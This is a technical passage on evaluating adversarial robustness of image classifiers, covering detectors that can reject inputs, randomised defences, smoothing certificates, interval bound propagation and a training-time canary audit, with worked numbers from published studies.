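Purifiers were less consistent. The next table gives the success rates of two attacks against three purifiers, each used with the same ordinary classifier. One attack used a simple averaging filter as its substitute purifier, and the other used DDIM, a fast diffusion method. SSNI is a diffusion purifier that adjusts the noise for each image.

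| Target | Averaging filter as substitute | DDIM as substitute |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| SSNI | 13.2% | 91.2% |

SSNI looks much safer than JPEG compression when the attacker's substitute is the averaging filter, but less safe when the substitute is DDIM. Neither attacker had any access to the target, so calling an attack "black-box" isn't enough to specify the test. A fair comparison has to use the same set of substitutes for every defence, include some substitutes that resemble each defence, and combine the results image by image.

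## How can defences that reject inputs, randomise or give proofs be compared with ordinary classifiers?

Ordinary robust accuracy assumes that a classifier labels every image and gives an image the same label each time. But MagNet can refuse to label an image, and DiffPure may label the same image differently on two runs. Randomised smoothing can prove, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain size changes an image's label, which a failed attack cannot show. All three can be compared with ordinary classifiers only if the scoring is adjusted.

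### Scoring a classifier that can refuse

A typical detector gives each image a suspicion score and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts such a system as robust on an image if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget.

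The first condition stops a detector from scoring 100% by rejecting everything. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels 900 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack alters 300 of those so that the system still accepts them but labels them wrongly. Its measured robust accuracy with detection is 600/1,000, or 60%.

A classifier that never rejects inputs gets the same score under this definition as under the ordinary one, so it can be compared directly with one that does. The classifier that can reject has an easier task, though, because rejecting an input under attack counts as a success. If rejections cause problems, testers should also report how often an attacker can force one.

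Many papers report only separate error rates. Tramèr adds these up to get a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false-alarm rate + miss rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and the miss rate is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%. Subtracting all three from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This minimum holds only for the attack used in the test, because a stronger attack could raise the miss rate.

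Some papers report only the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from this area alone. Of two detectors with an area of 0.95, one might catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms, while the other catches none until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve so that readers can see how much each threshold reduces clean accuracy.

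### Why the threshold comes first

Testers have to fix the false-alarm rate, and with it the threshold, before the attack. Suppose a detector rejects images with a score above 10. An attacker has no reason to push the score much lower, so many adversarial examples will score between 9 and 10. If the designers then lower the threshold to 9, the detector catches all of these, but an attacker who knew the new threshold would have aimed below 9. The test would therefore give little evidence of how well the detector works at the threshold the designers propose to use.

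The attack must also fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. Fooling the detector alone is easy, since it accepts most unaltered images. If an attack on the classifier alone succeeds on 95% of images and the detector rejects 90% of those altered images, the attack defeats the complete system on 9.5% of images. But an attack designed to fool both parts might succeed on far more.

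In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they examined. Many failed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Carlini and colleagues later discouraged researchers from citing that work as a reason to test against such an attacker, since resisting one is the bare minimum.

### Detection at one distance, classification at half

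Tramèr proved that a robust detector for changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is at least as robust for changes of size ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

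To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x′. If the detector accepts x′, its label is correct. If it rejects x′, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of x′, because x is one. By the triangle inequality, whichever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust over that distance, so the label is still correct.

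Error-correcting codes have the same property. The codes 00000, 11100 and 00111 from the earlier example differ in at least three bits, so a receiver can detect any two flipped bits but correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every image that has another image within ε/2 to which the classifier gives a different label. This detector may also reject clean images, so its clean accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

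Both constructions require a search through every image within a given distance, which is intractable for a deep network. The result is therefore a plausibility check, not a practical way to build a classifier. It suggests comparing a detector's claim at ε with the best known classifiers at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. These are four of the comparisons:

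| Dataset | Detector's budget | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at half that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 (The Odds are Odd) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

An implausible claim could still be true, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this because too little training data seemed to limit robustness more than too little computation. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. A false claim can also pass the check, as The Odds are Odd did, though an attack by Tramèr and colleagues defeated its defence completely.

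Certified defences give the check some support, because their scores don't depend on an attack. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that distance, 8/255. The reduction needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover patches measured by their area.

### One attempt or many

A randomised classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability p. Its expected accuracy is the average of p over all test images, which is the right measure if the attacker gets one attempt per image. If the attacker can submit the same image N times, and the classifier draws fresh random numbers each time, the chance that every answer is correct is pᴺ. For p = 0.9 and ten attempts, this is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the chance of at least one error is about 65%.

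Expected accuracy doesn't determine how a classifier copes with repeated attempts:

| Classifier | Accuracy, one attempt | Share with no error in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90% of images, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |
| Right with probability 0.9 on every image | 90% | 35% |

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by repeatedly trying to fool a randomised defence. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary randomised smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The fixed-noise version's accuracy stayed constant as the number of attempts grew, but the ordinary version's accuracy fell, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input.

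Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attack. Under PGD, the fixed and random versions of smoothing were about equally accurate once each vote used five or more copies of the input. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point gain from fresh noise may not be robustness, since an attack that works poorly against noise would produce the same gap. Lee and Kim's stronger attack later reduced the original DiffPure to 47%.

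Carlini and colleagues suggest checking an attack on a randomised defence by first running it with the random numbers fixed. If it still fails, it is probably not working properly. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness step by step and see whether the success rate falls.

Papers on randomised defences should state how many runs each prediction combines, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether a single error counts as a successful attack. In Kassis and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack, DiffPure's score more than doubled when only a majority of the ten runs had to be right rather than all ten. Papers should also state what the attacker knows about the random numbers and how many random draws each attack step averages over, as in EOT.

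*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier stays correct when the change to the image is random. A high score on this measure can't replace robust accuracy. If one random change in a million causes an error, the score is 99.9999%, but an attacker who can find that change always succeeds. In most of the paper's tests, adversarial training improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness. Methods designed for random changes kept more clean accuracy but did worse in the worst case.

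### What a smoothing certificate proves

In randomised smoothing, an ordinary classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label is the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how much an attacker can alter the image without changing the result.

Suppose the ordinary classifier answers "cat" with probability p, greater than ½, when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each colour value of image x. An attacker who changes the image by δ also moves the centre of the noise by δ. We want to know how far this can lower the probability of "cat".

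1. The images that the classifier calls "cat" form a region with probability p under noise centred on x. We assume nothing else about the region.
2. Of all such regions, the one that loses the most probability when the centre moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
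4. After the move, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ away, so the probability of "cat" is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. This is more than ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32 in ℓ2. No smaller change can alter the smoothed classifier's label. To certify the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 with the same noise, p would have to be above 0.977.

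Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of these copies are labelled "cat", the lower bound gives a radius of 0.316, slightly smaller than the 0.320 that p = 0.9 would give. If the lower bound is ½ or less, the program abstains. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

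The proof for a smoothed classifier applies to an ideal vote over all possible noise. In use, the classifier takes a vote over perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and abstains if the result is close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can push the winning class's share of the vote close to ½ and make the classifier abstain often. A smoothed classifier in use is therefore also random and able to reject inputs, and its certificate doesn't rule out forced abstentions.

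Smoothing works poorly with a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier. This raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a classifier trained on noisy images. Like DiffPure, this defence adds noise and then removes it, but its vote over many noisy copies of the input provides a proof of robustness.

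### Interval bound propagation

For ℓ∞ budgets, researchers often use interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates bounds on the values each neuron can take. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a tiny network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose inputs each range from −1 to 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting that from 2 also gives a value between 0 and 2, which proves that y is never negative. In a classifier, the same calculation can prove that the correct logit stays above all the others.

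The ranges can be much too wide because IBP ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for an x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP uses only each neuron's range, which is 0 to 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

More precise verifiers split the problem into smaller cases and calculate bounds for each. With unlimited time they can determine whether each image is robust, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Designers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss with an attack, which can underestimate it, while IBP training uses the calculated ranges, which can overestimate it. Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP combine the two. SABR applies IBP only to a small region around an adversarial example,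 and MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of the two losses.

### Intervals from proofs and attacks

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proof for the whole budget. True robust accuracy cannot be lower, because every certified image is robust. It also cannot be higher than accuracy under a valid attack, so for certified accuracy c, true robust accuracy t and measured robust accuracy m,

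c ≤ t ≤ m

Mao and colleagues measured both ends of this interval for networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Budget | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
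| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |

At 2/255, the intervals for SABR and IBP do not overlap. The SABR network's true robust accuracy is at least 63.61% and the IBP network's is at most 56.10%, so SABR leads by at least 7.5 points on these images, and no future attack can reverse that order.

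The intervals for MTL-IBP and adversarial training overlap. At 2/255, MTL-IBP lies between 64.41% and 67.69% and adversarial training between 0% and 72.41%, so the adversarially trained network could be up to 8 points better or far worse. At 8/255, it could be at most about half a point better than MTL-IBP.

The adversarially trained network's certified score of "about 0%" comes from a test in which Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image and it certified none of the first ten. This doesn't show that almost every image has an adversarial example. The verifier may have run out of time on images that are robust, since adversarial training does nothing to make a network easy to verify.

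A smoothing certificate can also be lower than the classifier's true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be proved from p alone, where p is the probability that the base classifier returns the predicted class under noise. It assumes the worst possible decision boundary, and a real network's boundary may be further away. Estimating p from a finite number of samples also limits the radius. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has an infinite robust radius, but 100,000 samples can certify only about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

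### Current certified scores

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that a single score per method is misleading, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures.

With this tuning, SABR gained more than a percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy over earlier results at 2/255. At 8/255, the methods differed little, and certified accuracy has stalled at around 35%. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but this accuracy is not proven to hold against other attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, Mao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 27.7% at 1/255, which Kaulen and colleagues raised by about two percentage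 points.

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their score on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead used images set aside from the training set, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Choosing settings on the test images leaves the proofs for those images valid, but the resulting percentages overstate the share of new images the same method would certify.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method in its table. It calculates the effect of the smoothing noise from a locally linear approximation of the network, whereas Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. If the approximation is poor, the certified radius could be too large, so the two kinds of score shouldn't be ranked together.

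### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for a defence's weakest points by planting wrong labels, called canaries, in the training data. For CIFAR-10 their method works like this:

1. Use a separately trained network to find the 1% of training images (500) that seem closest to a class boundary.
2. Replace each one's label with the most likely wrong class.
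3. Train the defended network on the altered dataset.
4. Keep the canaries that the network has learned, meaning that it now gives them the wrong label.
5. Run PGD on these, within 8/255, to bring back the original label.

With Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the network learned 67.40% of the canaries, and the attack reversed 91.10% of those. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the images that the same network had classified correctly.

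The two rates measure different things, because the standard attack turns a correct answer into an error, while the canary attack turns a planted error back into the correct answer. The canaries were also chosen for being close to a boundary, and a network may easily return to the original label when its other training images all support that label. The 91.10% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could fool the network on 91% of ordinary images, and its accuracy under the standard attack was still 51.31%.

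Choosing canaries near a boundary explains only part of the gap between their reversal rate and the ordinary success rate. In a test with TRADES, the reversal rate was 64.29% for canaries chosen near a boundary and 53.91% for those chosen at random. The ordinary success rate was about 39% in both cases, so much of the gap seems to come from the planted labels.

The reversal rate is also an unreliable way to rank defences, because each network learns a different number of canaries:

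| Training | Learned, of 500 | Reversed | Reversed, share of learned | Reversed, share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 337 | 307 | 91.1% | 61.4% |
| MART | 403 | 357 | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 490 | 315 | 64.3% | 63.0% |

TRADES looks by far the best when results are measured as a share of learned canaries, but Mądry and colleagues' method is slightly ahead as a share of all 500 canaries.

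For certified defences, the audit can test the proofs themselves, since a single successful change within a certified radius would refute the certificate. Jung and Szyller found no such change for randomised smoothing or for CROWN-IBP, a variant of IBP with tighter bounds. The certificates also reflected how fragile the canaries were. With smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary images.
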